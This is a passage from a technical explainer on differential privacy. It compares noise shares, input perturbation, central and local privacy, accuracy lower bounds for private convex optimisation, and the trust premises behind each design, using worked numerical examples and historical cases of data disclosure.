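| 1,000,000 | 0.0048 | 1,000 | 22,000 |

Balle and Wang proved that, once ε is large, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of at least Δ/√(2ε) for any δ of practical interest, so a better analysis of the same noise cannot reduce it below this value. Zhao and colleagues proved that the required standard deviation approaches this value as ε grows.

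Regression hides a record less well than averaging because the noise shares added to the features are smaller. Fukuchi and colleagues chose the size of these shares to replace a ridge penalty of 2M/ε, not to hide the features. Suppose M = 1 and a contributor's feature vector x, of length 1, changes to −x. The two vectors are 2 apart, and the noise on each entry has variance 2/(nε), so the mean log-ratio is 4/(2 · 2/(nε)) = nε. The local ε is therefore at least n times the ε of the model.

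In the earlier regression with 10,000 contributors, 10 features and ε = 1, the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 0.014. The formula of Fukuchi and colleagues gives a local ε of about 730, while the exact condition, applied to q and p as one message, gives about 10,600.

### What an ε of 300 protects

*Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing ε, gives the example of ε = 20, where the definition restricts the probability of an outcome only if the same outcome has a probability below e^(−20), or about two in a billion, on the neighbouring dataset. If ε is 300, the factor e^ε is about 10^130, so the threshold is about 10^(−130).

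Even ε = 2.2 gives away a lot. With randomised response, it means that nine answers out of ten are true, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of reconstruction attacks. According to NIST's draft guidance (2023), the consensus is that ε up to 1 gives strong protection in most cases, and it is unclear how well larger values protect people. Many deployments have used values up to 20.

For Gaussian noise, one can also calculate directly what a message reveals. Whoever runs the database receives 0.569 and knows that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.048, so they can be 95% sure that Ana's number is between about 0.47 and 0.66, meaning that she took pills on roughly half to two-thirds of nights. If they only want to tell someone who took a pill every night from someone who never did, they will guess wrong less than once in 10^24 messages.

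The noise hides small differences. By the exact condition, it gives ε = 1 between two numbers no more than 0.013 apart, which is about five nights a year. It hides whether Ana took a pill on 219 nights or 222, but that is probably not the fact she wanted to keep private.

Noise shares with a large ε don't stop an attacker from reconstructing a record, because the noisy record is itself a good reconstruction. A large ε could still prevent reconstruction from scratch under some other mechanisms, particularly those that send one short noisy summary of a long record. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018) extends this argument, mentioned in the first section, to local privacy in large-scale learning.

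Suppose the 10 features in the regression are yes-or-no facts. To keep feature vectors no longer than 1, the analyst might code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 0.32. With noise of 0.014 on each entry, whoever runs the database would hardly ever misread one. The census experiments of Fukuchi and colleagues included marital status as a feature. At their largest sample, with a model ε of 0.1, the noise on each feature would have a standard deviation of about 0.003. If they coded their 13 features in the same way, the gap between "married" and "not married" would be about 90 times that standard deviation.

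The noise hides labels better than it hides x. In the regression, the noise on each entry of p has a standard deviation of 0.4. Even a database that knows x almost exactly can estimate a label between −1 and 1 to within about 0.4 at best.

### Turning up the noise

Because their local guarantee weakens as n grows, Fukuchi and colleagues suggest that contributors run the scheme with αε in place of ε, for some α between 0 and 1. The model then has the stronger guarantee αε, the local ε falls in proportion to √α by their formula, and the bound on the excess empirical risk rises from order 1/n to order 1/(αn).

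For the average, α = 0.1 makes every share ten times larger. Ana's message then carries noise of 0.48, and her local ε falls from 300 to 10.4. The noise in the published average rises to 0.0048, about the same as the sampling error of 0.005, so the total error in estimating the wider population's average rises by about 40%. Whether the lower ε justifies the extra error depends on how useful an ε of 10 is.

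For regression the remedy is weak, because the standard deviation of the shares on the features grows only as 1/√α. The local ε is still at least αnε, or 1,000 in the regression above with α = 0.1. To keep it at a fixed level, α has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. But then αn is constant, and so is the error bound. Additional contributors no longer improve the model at all. (The formula of Fukuchi and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, since √(αn) also stays fixed only if α shrinks as 1/n.)

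### One noise vector for everyone

Yilin Kang and colleagues also thought this local guarantee too weak, but in *Input Perturbation* they give up most of the protection against the database in return for accuracy. The variance of their noise is of order 1/n², compared with 1/n for a noise share. They claim (ε, δ)-differential privacy for the model and "some kind of privacy" for the records, and describe the method as a bridge between the central and local models.

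The database trains on records with noisy features and unchanged labels. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, (xᵢ + z, yᵢ))

by N steps of gradient descent. Each entry of z is normal with variance

c · G²N log(1/δ) / (n(n − 1)√Λ ε²),

for an unspecified constant c. The vector z has no index i. The algorithm adds the same z to every record, and the privacy proof relies on this.

Noise this small can make the model private, but it barely hides Ana's record from the database. If everyone adds the same z, the average of the messages is 0.3124 + z. This is output perturbation, and z needs a standard deviation of only 0.00048 for the model to be private. Its variance is of order 1/n². Ana's message is 0.6 plus noise with that same standard deviation. Even if the database saw only her message, her local ε would be over two million.

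**The database can recover every record if it knows one.** Every message contains the same noise z, so the database can subtract a record it knows, such as that of a staff member who contributed, from the matching message to get z, and then subtract z from the other messages. If the contributors add the noise themselves, they all have to know z, and any of them could tell the database. If the database draws z instead, it must already hold the raw records. Often the database wouldn't need an accomplice. Among 10,000 people, somebody probably took no sleeping pills, in which case the smallest message is z.

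Larger noise would not help, because the difference between any two messages always equals the difference between the two records. No finite ε exists for the list of messages that the database sees.

**The noise can cancel in the model.** For logistic regression, the gradient on a noisy record is −s·y(x + z), where s is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. At w = 0, every s is ½, so the average gradient is

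−(1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ − (z/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ.

If half the labels are +1 and half are −1, the second sum is zero and z cancels. When training starts from w = 0, the first step uses the exact gradient of the private records, and a model published after that step contains no noise.

The proof does not account for this because of a mistake about signs. It treats the noise in the gradient as z times a factor C, the average of the terms −sᵢyᵢ, and relies on strong convexity to keep C from being small. But strong convexity puts a lower limit only on the size of each record's gradient, not on the average, because positive and negative terms can cancel however large they are. The proof also adds up the privacy losses of the N steps with a rule that assumes fresh noise at every step, but z is the same throughout.

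The cancellation isn't limited to the first step. Adding the same z to everyone's features just moves the whole dataset sideways. If the model has an intercept and the penalty leaves it out, as is common, then

w·(x + z) + b = w·x + (b + w·z),

and the intercept b can absorb the entire shift. The best w is the same as without any noise. The minimiser therefore reveals every parameter except the intercept exactly, and as the first section showed for exact minimisers, no ε describes that.

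**Independent noise of the same size is too small.** A more charitable reading of the scheme has each contributor draw a separate z. This removes the previous problems, but the noise is below the minimum for independent shares given in the previous section. With a standard deviation of 0.00048 on each message, the noise in the average of 10,000 messages has a standard deviation of 0.0000048, and the exact condition gives a model ε of about 300. The sensitivity of the average is 20.6 times this standard deviation, the same ratio as for Ana's message under the scheme of Fukuchi and colleagues.

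For the average of 10,000 numbers at δ = 0.00001, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Who adds what | Noise on each message | Noise in the average | ε against the model user | ε against the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database adds noise to the result | none | 0.00048 | 1 | no finite value |
| Contributors add independent shares | 0.048 | 0.00048 | 1 | 300 |
| Contributors add one common draw | 0.00048 | 0.00048 | 1 | no finite value |
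| Contributors add independent draws of that size | 0.00048 | 0.0000048 | 300 | over 2 million |
| Contributors each add the full noise | 4.84 | 0.048 | below 0.01 | 1 |

Kang and colleagues tested their method by training logistic regression on six datasets and a small neural network on the three largest (Adult, KDDCup99 and a set of bank marketing records), with ε between 0.01 and 0.25. The method was about as accurate as the best of the central methods they compared it with, and more accurate than objective perturbation with Gaussian noise. On some datasets its excess empirical risk was close to zero.

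These experiments measure test accuracy and excess risk. Kang and colleagues did not try to recover a record from the noisy data or the model, and they leave the analysis of how well the method protects individuals to future work. One would expect high accuracy if the noise is too small or cancels out, so the results are no evidence for the privacy claim. The comparison with other methods isn't informative either, since those methods had to add enough noise to guarantee their ε.

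### What to ask of a scheme that adds noise to data

A contributor who hears that the analyst "adds noise to the data" or that the model is "differentially private with ε = 1" still doesn't know what the database can see. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of how to label private systems, said that a privacy claim should state the deployment model as well as ε, δ and the unit of privacy. NIST's draft guidance describes a pyramid with ε at the top and the threat model as part of the base, where each layer depends on the ones below it.

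For the schemes in this section, a contributor would need to know whom the guarantee protects against, its ε, and whose randomness it relies on. Noise shares give ε = 1 against the model user but ε = 300 against the database, so reporting only the first value is true but misleading. Each ε should be calculated with a formula that is valid at that value, which rules out the usual Gaussian rule for nearly every local guarantee when there are many contributors.

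The easiest question to forget is who draws the noise, whether the draws are independent, and who else knows them. The method of Kang and colleagues fails on all three points if contributors share z. Even with independent shares, the model guarantee depends on other people, since Ana's ε of 1 against the model user relies on noise that 9,999 strangers added. If all of them told the model user what they drew, only her own share would still hide her number in the published average, and her ε against the model user would also be 300.

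## The accuracy cost of privacy against the database

For an ε of 1 against the database, Ana and the other 9,999 people would each have to add noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 to a number between 0 and 1. The loss in accuracy is far larger when the resulting average is compared with the one a trusted database could publish at ε = 1 than when it is compared with the exact average, which has a sampling error of its own. The same is true of models in general.

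### What a trusted database can achieve

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in a paper subtitled *Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds*, worked out how well a trusted database can do. They considered convex losses whose gradients have length at most G, with parameters that must stay in a region of diameter R. The smallest excess empirical risk that an (ε, δ)-private method can guarantee is of order

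GR·√d/(εn),

and for Λ-strongly convex losses it is of order

(G²/Λ)·d/(ε²n²).

Both expressions leave out constants and logarithms, and the second is tight only if Λ is not much smaller than G/R. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta add up the losses instead of averaging them, so their figures are n times larger. If δ is 0, d replaces √d in the first expression and d² replaces d in the second.

Objective perturbation already had errors of this order for smooth losses. For support vector machines, training on the Huber loss instead of the original one can leave an error of order √d/(ε√n), which is √n times too large. Noisy gradient descent needs no smoothness. In the version of Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, the database does the following:

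1. Start at any point w in the region.
2. Pick one record at random, compute the gradient of its loss at w, and add a vector of normal noise.
3. Move w a small step against the noisy gradient. If w leaves the region, bring it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about n² times and publish the last w.

Each entry of the noise has standard deviation G·√(32 ln(n/δ) ln(1/δ))/ε. With 10,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 87G. The noise is therefore much larger than any one gradient, but it partly averages out over the 100 million steps.

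With T = n², all T steps can share one privacy budget. Apart from logarithmic factors, each step needs only as much noise as a single release of one person's gradient. Each step uses a given person's record with probability only 1/n, which cuts the step's privacy loss by a factor of about n. The losses of successive steps are also partly random and tend to cancel, so the total over T steps grows roughly as √T instead of T. Since √T is n, this growth offsets the reduction from random sampling.

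By a standard bound, gradient descent with T noisy gradients of typical length g ends within about Rg/√T of the minimum, up to a logarithmic factor. If the noise entries have standard deviation σ, then g is about σ√d, so taking T = n² gives an error of about Rσ√d/n.

This accounting fails for δ = 0 because the cancellation between steps is very likely but not certain. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta instead draw the model at random with probability density proportional to exp(−εnJ(w)/(2GR)), so models with lower J(w) are exponentially more likely.

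For the average of 10,000 numbers at ε = 1, this density is a bell curve around 0.3124 with standard deviation √(2/n), or 0.014. That is 100 times the standard deviation of the exponential noise in output perturbation, 0.00014. The excess risk, about 0.0001, matches the rate for general convex losses, d/(εn), but a much lower excess risk is possible because the squared loss is strongly convex. The better rate comes from using half the privacy budget on output perturbation to find a small region that almost certainly contains the minimum, then drawing the model only from that region.

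### Why no private method does better

The lower bounds come from the problem of privately averaging vectors in d dimensions. Suppose each record is a vector whose entries are each either +1/√d or −1/√d, so it has length 1. For every (ε, δ)-private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, there is a dataset of n such records for which the published average is likely to be off by a distance of order √d/(εn).

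With the loss ½‖w − z‖², the average of the data minimises the empirical risk, and the excess risk of any w is half its squared distance from that average. The lower bound d/(ε²n²) follows directly.

To prove a lower bound for general convex losses, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta use the linear loss −w·z on each record z, with w restricted to vectors of length at most 1. The best w points in the direction of the sum of the records. They choose datasets whose sum has a known length M of order √d/ε. If a private algorithm could find this direction accurately, multiplying its answer by M/n would give a more accurate average than privacy allows. The direction must therefore be wrong by a constant amount on some dataset. The excess loss on that dataset is at least a constant fraction of the average's length, M/n, which is of order √d/(εn).

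We still have to show that private averages must have this error. For δ = 0, a counting argument is enough. We can choose 2^(d/2) of the possible records so that any two are at least 1/8 apart, and make, for each one, a dataset of n copies of it. On each of these datasets, an accurate algorithm must output a point near the repeated record with probability at least ½.

Any other dataset differs from the first in n records, and each replacement changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε. When the algorithm runs on the first dataset, it therefore lands near each of the other points with probability at least ½e^(−εn). These events exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, which forces n to be at least about 0.35d/ε. With fewer records, no ε-private algorithm can be accurate. If n is larger, one can pad such a small dataset with pairs of opposite records that cancel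 in the sum. This reduces the error in proportion to 1/n, so the unavoidable error is of order d/(εn).

When δ > 0, the factor e^(−εn) comes with an additive term that invalidates the counting argument, so the proof relies instead on fingerprinting codes, which publishers use to trace pirated copies. Each buyer's copy carries a different codeword, designed so that any copy a group of buyers splices together identifies at least one of them. An accurate average of codewords is such a copy, so it identifies a contributor, which a private algorithm cannot allow.

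### When sampling error hides the cost

These bounds compare the private model with the best fit to the training records, but most analysts care about new records. On these, even the best non-private method has an excess loss of order GR/√n, because it has seen only a sample. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019) proved in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* that, up to logarithmic factors, the best private excess loss on new records is the larger of this sampling error and the private excess loss on the training records.

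The error from privacy noise, √d/(εn), shrinks faster than the sampling error, 1/√n, so the sampling error is larger once n exceeds about d/ε². Including the usual factor for Gaussian noise at δ = 0.00001 raises this threshold to about 23d/ε². That is around 230 records for a model with 10 parameters at ε = 1, and around 2.3 million for one with 1,000 parameters at ε = 0.1.

The 2014 analysis gave a weaker guarantee for general convex losses on new records, of order d^(1/4)/√(εn), which falls only as n^(−1/4) when there are about as many parameters as records. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020), which introduced the phased output perturbation described earlier, achieves the better rate with about n gradient computations instead of n². Once d exceeds n, privacy increases the excess loss.

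The average of 10,000 numbers is past that point too, since output perturbation's noise was only a tenth of the sampling error.

### Full noise on every record

Without a trusted database, the noise added to the 10,000 messages produces noise of 0.048 in their average. This is √n = 100 times the noise that output perturbation adds, and it raises the excess risk by a factor of 10,000, from about 0.00000012 to 0.0012.

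The extra factor of √n in the noise comes from adding noise to every message separately, and isn't specific to averages. A trusted database can hide one person's effect on the total with a single draw of noise, about the size of one person's data. In the local model, each message needs its own draw of about that size to hide its sender. The sum of these n draws grows as √n, because independent errors partly cancel, while the database's single draw doesn't grow with n.

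Measured against the population, however, the sampling error is 0.005 and the total error under full local noise is 0.049, about ten times as much. The 10,000 noisy messages therefore give about the same accuracy as 106 exact ones. The ratio between the two errors is the same for every n, because both fall as 1/√n. With a trusted database, by contrast, the error added for privacy becomes negligible relative to the sampling error as n grows.

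For models that need iterative training, a local protocol can use gradient descent with a different contributor at each step. The server sends the current w to one person, who replies with the gradient of the loss on his or her own record plus full noise, and the server takes a step and moves on to the next person. Two gradients can differ by 2G, so σ has to be about 9.7G at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The earlier bound Rσ√d/√T applies again, but now T is n, since each person answers once. The error is therefore of order

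GR·√d/(ε√n).

In *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Non-interactive Local Model of Differential Privacy*, Wang, Gaboardi and colleagues (2020) credit Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright with establishing this rate in 2013 and with proving that no local protocol that contacts each person only once can improve on it, even for linear losses.

One consequence is that the number of records needed is roughly squared. Take the earlier requirements for logistic regression, with 100 parameters, ‖w₀‖ = 5 and a target error of 0.05. With σ = 9.7, a trusted database needs Rσ√d/n to be at most 0.05, which takes 9,700 records. The local protocol needs Rσ√d/√n to be at most 0.05, which takes 9,700², or 94 million. (The sampling requirement was about 30,000 for either, before constants.)

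*Information-constrained optimization* (2021) expresses the same cost relative to ordinary training on a sample. Local privacy multiplies the optimal error by √d/ε for convex losses and by d/ε² for strongly convex ones. For strongly convex losses, letting contributors choose the type of noise based on earlier messages reduces the error by at most a constant factor.

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, trace these costs to how little an ε-private message can reveal about the population it came from. Suppose half the people in one town take sleeping pills, and a fraction ½ + γ in another. With exact answers from one of the towns, it takes about 1/γ² of them to tell which town it is. If each answer first passes through a local randomiser with a small ε, it carries only about ε² times as much information about the town, so it takes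 about 1/(ε²γ²) answers. When the record has d entries, that small amount of information is spread across all of them.

#### Better randomisers

The lower bounds allow for less error than Gaussian noise produces. At ε = 1, Ana could instead send a single bit that is 1 with probability 0.27 + 0.46z, where z is her number. For z = 0.6, that probability is about 55%. The database then estimates the average of everyone's numbers by subtracting 0.27 from the average of the bits and dividing by 0.46.

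This is randomised response adapted to numbers between 0 and 1, and it satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The total error for 10,000 people is about 0.011 instead of 0.049, so their messages give about the same accuracy as 2,100 exact ones, rather than 106. A trusted database is still more accurate, since output perturbation with δ = 0 needs noise of only 0.00014.

Duchi and colleagues found a similar gain in an experiment on real data, estimating the proportions of people who used various drugs. Adding Laplace noise, a common choice, gave about five times the mean squared error of the mechanism their theory identified as optimal. For estimating the frequencies of several categories, randomised response is optimal, according to their earlier paper, *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013).

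The same paper shows that local privacy reduces accuracy when data have no fixed limits. If an analyst knows only that a quantity has a variance of at most 1, the best mean squared error for its average rises from order 1/n to order 1/(ε√n) under local privacy. With 10,000 people and ε = 1, the typical error rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1. The error rises because the analyst must either cut off extreme values, which biases the average, or add enough noise to hide them.

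Local privacy also removes much of the advantage of sparse models. Suppose only k of the d parameters are nonzero. Ordinary sparse regression then estimates the parameters to within a distance of about √(k log d/n), so irrelevant features add very little error. For one-round local protocols, *Improved Analysis of Sparse Linear Regression in Local Differential Privacy Model* (2023) proves a lower bound of order √(dk log d/n)/ε. With a million people, 1,000 features, five of them relevant, and ε = 1, these formulas give 0.006 without privacy and 0.19 with local privacy. Contacting people one after another lowers the bound only by a factor of √(log d), to 0.07 here.

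### One round or many

Gradient descent is slow when each step uses only one user's data. Smith, Thakurta and colleagues (2017), in *Is Interaction Necessary for Distributed Private Learning?*, pointed out that the best local methods then known for logistic regression and support vector machines needed n rounds of communication for n users. At one second per round, a million users would take more than eleven days, even if every phone were online when its turn came. By contrast, Google's Chrome browser and Apple's iOS collect statistics under local privacy in a single round.

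Grouping people greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. If the server sends the same w to n/T people at once and averages their replies, T rounds give an error of about R·√(G²/T + dσ²/n). The second term comes from the privacy noise and doesn't depend on T, so more rounds reduce the error only a little once T reaches nG²/(dσ²). For 10,000 people, 10 parameters and σ = 9.7G, that happens after 11 rounds.

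Going from a few rounds to one is much harder, except for squared loss. The average squared loss depends on the records only through the averages of xxᵀ and yx, apart from a constant. Each person can therefore send noisy copies of their own xxᵀ and yx once, and the server can average them and minimise the resulting function. The matrix has d² entries, but the noise in them partly cancels in any one direction and changes the curvature by only about σ√(d/n). The error is of order √d/(ε√n), the same as with many rounds. Smith and colleagues proved that one-round linear regression needs on the order of d/(ε²a²) records for a target error a.

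For other losses, no short list of averages describes the whole function. The server has to decide what to ask before it knows where the minimum is. It could ask everyone about the loss at every point of a fine grid, but a grid with spacing a has about (1/a)^d points. For general convex losses, the one-round protocol of Smith and colleagues needs roughly 2^d/(ε²a^(d+1)) records. With d = 10, a = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is about 10^14 records, more than 10,000 times the world's population, while the formula for linear regression gives 1,000.

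#### Lower bounds for one round

Smith and colleagues also proved that exponential growth in d is unavoidable, but only for protocols that measure the function near chosen points, for example through noisy gradients. Protocols with better-designed queries might obtain information about the function as a whole.

The 2008 paper that introduced the local model described a contrived learning problem that no one-round protocol can solve efficiently. Half of the possible records reveal a key, and the other half are useless for learning without it. A server that can query people twice can learn the key in the first round and use it in the second. Daniely and Feldman (2018) found natural examples in *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation*. One is learning a linear separator, a rule that classifies by the sign of w·x, from records with d yes-or-no features. Any one-round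 protocol for this problem needs at least 2^(Ω(d))/e^ε records, where the exponent Ω(d) grows at least in proportion to d, while protocols with many rounds need only polynomially many.

The proof turns the questions of a one-round protocol into a short, fixed list of functions. For any true classifier and any distribution of records, at least one function on the list must be correlated with the classifier. Such a list exists only if some representation of the records separates the two classes by a wide margin for every classifier in the family. Linear separators over yes-or-no features have no such representation, because in any representation some of them leave only an exponentially small gap between the classes.

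*Interaction is necessary for distributed learning with privacy or communication constraints* (Dagan and Feldman, 2019) proves that learning linear separators without interaction requires a number of records exponential in either d or 1/a, even when the margin is large. This implies the same kind of bound for convex Lipschitz losses. The difficulty is therefore not limited to classifiers with tiny gaps, which ERM with bounded parameters and a fixed error a effectively ignores. The proof constructs pairs of populations whose low-order averages nearly agree but which need different classifiers. It does not apply to squared loss, which depends only on averages of products of two entries. The paper leaves open what a few rounds of interaction could achieve.

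The number of rounds also matters under weaker forms of trust. *On the Limits of Sparse Linear Model with Shuffled Differential Privacy* (2026) studies sparse regression in which each user holds many records and an intermediary shuffles the messages before the server sees them. The error due to privacy contains a factor of √d with one round, however many records each user has, but √k with several.

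Questioning the same people repeatedly can help further. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) describes a problem that requires exponentially more people if the protocol can question each person only once.

#### Polynomial approximations

Several papers study when one round of communication is enough. *Empirical Risk Minimization in Non-interactive Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Gaboardi and Xu, 2018) has each contributor send a noisy value of their loss at every point of a coarse grid. The server fits a polynomial to the averages and minimises it. The smoother the loss, the coarser the grid can be. The loss doesn't have to be convex, and in one version each contributor sends a single bit.

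If all the partial derivatives of the loss have a common bound, the number of records the method needs grows only as 1/a⁴ instead of 1/a^(d+1). But the formula also contains the factor 4^(d(d+1)), which is about 10^66 for ten parameters. By the paper's comparison, the method needs fewer records than that of Smith and colleagues only when a is below about 1/16^d, which is about one in a trillion for ten parameters.

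Wang, Smith and Xu (2018), in *Noninteractive Locally Private Learning of Linear Models via Polynomial Approximations*, remove the exponential dependence on d for losses of the form f(y w·x), where f is convex and 1-Lipschitz, which covers logistic regression and support vector machines. The gradient is f′(y w·x)yx, and they approximate f′ by a polynomial, so the server needs unbiased estimates of powers of w·x. To estimate the square, for example, it multiplies inner products from two independently noisy copies of x, whose errors average to zero, because squaring one noisy inner product would also square its noise and bias the result. Each contributor therefore sends many noisy copies of the record at once, and the server can estimate the gradient at any w it reaches later.

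However, the copies share one privacy budget and their noise multiplies. The number of records needed is linear in d but of order (C/a³)^(c/a³) for constants C and c. At a = 0.1, this expression is (1,000C)^(1,000c). An earlier version of the bound was smaller, but Dagan and Feldman reported an error in it.

Very smooth losses such as logistic loss need polynomials of much lower degree. Wang, Gaboardi and colleagues list a 2017 bound by Zheng and others on the number of records, which grows faster than any fixed power of 1/a but more slowly than an exponential. With ten parameters, a = 0.1 and ε = 1, the bound is still more than 10^20 records if the unspecified constant in its exponent is 1. These are upper bounds, and real data may need far fewer records, but the bounds give contributors and analysts no useful guarantee. In practice, logistic regression has to either use one round with something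 like the quadratic approximation of Fukuchi and colleagues, which has a fixed error, or use a few more rounds.

The table lists the rates for G = R = 1 and constant Λ, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The example column gives the value of the formula for convex losses at n = 10,000, d = 10 and ε = 1.

| Setting | Convex loss | Example | Strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy, error on new records | 1/√n | 0.01 | 1/n |
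| Trusted database, error on training records | √d/(εn) | 0.0003 | d/(ε²n²) |
| Trusted database, error on new records | 1/√n + √d/(εn) | 0.01 | 1/n + d/(ε²n²) |
| Local, many rounds (or one round with squared loss) | √d/(ε√n) | 0.03 | d/(ε²n) |
| Local, one round, any convex loss (Smith and colleagues) | (√d/(ε²n))^(1/(d+1)) | 0.48 | – |

Every row except the last has a lower bound of the same order. An error of 0.48 is close to useless, since with G = R = 1 even the worst model in the region is within 1 of the best.

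Some researchers weaken the privacy guarantee instead of adding rounds. *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy* (2026) studies the case where only the labels are private, which would suit a study whose features are already public.

### Training on noisy features

Training a regression model on noisy records as if they were ordinary ones biases the model, although an average of noisy records stays unbiased because the noise has mean zero.

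Suppose the 10,000 people also report how sleepy they feel during the day, and the analyst fits a line that predicts this score y from the share x of nights with a pill. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure both from their midpoints, so that they run from −½ to ½, and suppose that both average zero. The best slope is the average of xy divided by the average of x². If each person sends x + u instead of x, where u is independent noise with variance s², the average of (x + u)y is still close to the average of xy. But the average of (x + u)² is close to var(x) + s². The slope therefore shrinks by the factor

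var(x)/(var(x) + s²).

The variance of x is at most 0.25, which occurs when half the people are at each end of the range. At that variance, noise shares of 0.048 give an s² of 0.0023, and the fitted line keeps 99% of its slope. The full local noise of 4.84 gives an s² of 23.4, and the line keeps only about 1% of its slope, so a strong relationship between pills and sleepiness would look like no relationship.

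Statisticians have long known this effect in measurements of all kinds. It is also the ridge-like term from the analysis of input perturbation, because noise on the features acts as a penalty of strength s² on the average loss. With noise shares, the penalty falls as 1/n and soon becomes negligible. With full local noise, it stays at 23.4 however many people take part, so collecting more data reduces the uncertainty in the estimated slope but not its bias.

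Because the noise variance s² is public, the analyst can correct the slope by subtracting s² from the average of (x + u)² before dividing. With several features, the analyst subtracts s² from each diagonal entry of the average of x̃x̃ᵀ, where x̃ is the noisy feature vector. By the post-processing rule, this correction does not weaken the privacy guarantee, and it gives the right slope for a large enough n.

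But the subtraction leaves a small difference between two large numbers. With 10,000 people, the average of (x + u)² is about 23.7, with a standard error of 23.7·√(2/n), or 0.33. Subtracting 23.4 leaves 0.25 with the same standard error, so the estimate is negative about 23% of the time, and the fitted line then slopes the wrong way. With several features, the corrected loss may curve downwards in some direction, so that it has no minimum and a solver goes to the edge of whatever region the analyst allows. Estimating var(x) to within 10% takes about 1.8 million people.

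The correction also assumes that everybody added the prescribed noise. If 2% of the contributors skip it, the average of u² falls by 0.47, which is more than var(x), and the corrected value is again negative. The correction also fails if an analyst trims every message to between −½ and ½, as they might because a share of nights can't be 12. The remaining error then depends on x and its variance is no longer 23.4, so subtracting 23.4 gives a meaningless result.

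It is better for contributors to add noise to the products that the regression needs, as in the one-round protocol for squared loss. Each person computes x² and xy and adds noise to both. Replacing one person changes the pair by at most 0.5, so noise with a standard deviation of 2.4 on each number gives ε = 1 for the whole record, including the sleepiness score. The noise in each average is 0.024, about a fourteenth of the 0.33 above, and nothing needs to be subtracted. If the true slope is 1, the estimate is typically off by about 14%. If a trusted database added noise to the same two averages instead, the estimate would be off by 0.14%.

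## Who must be trusted, and for what

For 10,000 people at ε = 1, replacing a trusted database with the one-bit local protocol roughly doubles the error of the average, from 0.005 to 0.011. Whether that price is worth paying depends on what could go wrong at the database. Trusting it means accepting four premises, and they can fail separately:

| Premise | Output perturbation | Noise shares | Full local noise, ε = 1 |
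|---|---|---|---|
| The staff will not read the records | Needed (they hold 0.6) | Needed (they hold 0.569) | Not needed |
| The database will add the right noise and publish nothing else | Needed | Only "publish nothing else" is needed | Not needed |
| Nobody will steal the records or force the database to hand them over | Needed until it deletes them | Needed until it deletes them | Not needed |
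| A new owner will keep the old owner's promises | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Objective perturbation has the same entries as output perturbation. Noise shares remove only half of one premise that Ana relies on. Her phone draws her noise, so the database can't omit it or add too little. But the noise is fixed once the messages arrive, and the database can still publish anything it computes from them. If it publishes the average for 100 people in Ana's village, the noise in their total has a standard deviation of only 0.48, and her ε against the readers is 10.4. If it publishes one average with her and one without, anyone can work out her 0.569.

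*Differential Privacy in the Shuffle Model* (Cheu, 2022) describes a party that holds everyone's raw data as a single point of failure. A thief or a government could obtain the data. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 suspended the confidentiality of US census records, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names of people of Japanese ancestry living in the Washington area. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published the evidence in 2007. Neither noise added to the published tables nor noise shares of the size Ana uses would have helped those people.

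The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe tested the last premise. When the company filed in March 2025, the data of about 15 million customers were among its main assets, and its privacy statement allowed it to transfer the data in a sale. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of $256 million, but a non-profit founded by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, then offered $305 million. More than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' consent. The court approved the non-profit's purchase in June, and the new owner promised to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. Customers had no say in who the bidders were, though the outcome may well be a good one.

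Local privacy could not have worked for this business, because a company can't report on someone's genome if the data it receives hides that genome. It suits database operators who want only statistics or a model.

Even with full local noise, Ana must trust the software that draws the noise, which is often written by the company that collects the messages. But an outside expert can inspect software on a phone more easily than software on a server.

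### Absent and colluding contributors

With noise shares, Ana must also trust the other contributors, whose noise provides most of her protection against the model user. Some of them may skip their noise, lose their connection before sending anything, or tell the model user what they drew. If only a fraction h of the contributors are honest and present, the variance of the useful noise in the total falls to h times its target. Its standard deviation falls to √h times the target, so by the usual Gaussian rule ε rises by a factor of about 1/√h. An ε of 1 becomes 1.05 if a tenth of the shares are missing, 1.4 if half are missing, and 2 if three quarters are missing.

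Regression is somewhat more fragile because the noise shares on the features also supply curvature. If contributors leave them out, the part of ε that comes from the determinants can rise by up to 1/h on the worst datasets. The database can compensate with an ordinary ridge penalty.

In a small group, each participant knows enough of the total noise to weaken the privacy guarantee, even without colluding with others. *Inherit Differential Privacy in Distributed Setting* (2016) gives the example of two parties who each add normal noise with half the required variance to a joint result. Either party can subtract its own noise, which leaves only half the required variance and raises ε by a factor of 1.4. Among 10,000 contributors, knowing one share of the noise makes no practical difference.

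The remedy is to increase the variance of each share from σ²/n to σ²/(hn). The idea goes back to *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006), which assumed that at least two thirds of the participants would survive and so multiplied the variance of each share by 3/2.

A large group can guard against absent or careless contributors with little loss of accuracy. If everyone turns out to be honest, the published average carries more noise than it needs, but the factor of 3/2 only raises the noise's standard deviation from 0.00048 to 0.00059, which is negligible compared with a sampling error of 0.005. Planning for only a tenth of contributors to be honest raises it to 0.0015 and increases the total error by less than 5%. Ana's own share of the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.15, which lowers her local ε from 300 to about 48. Planning for one honest person in a hundred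 increases the total error by about 40%.

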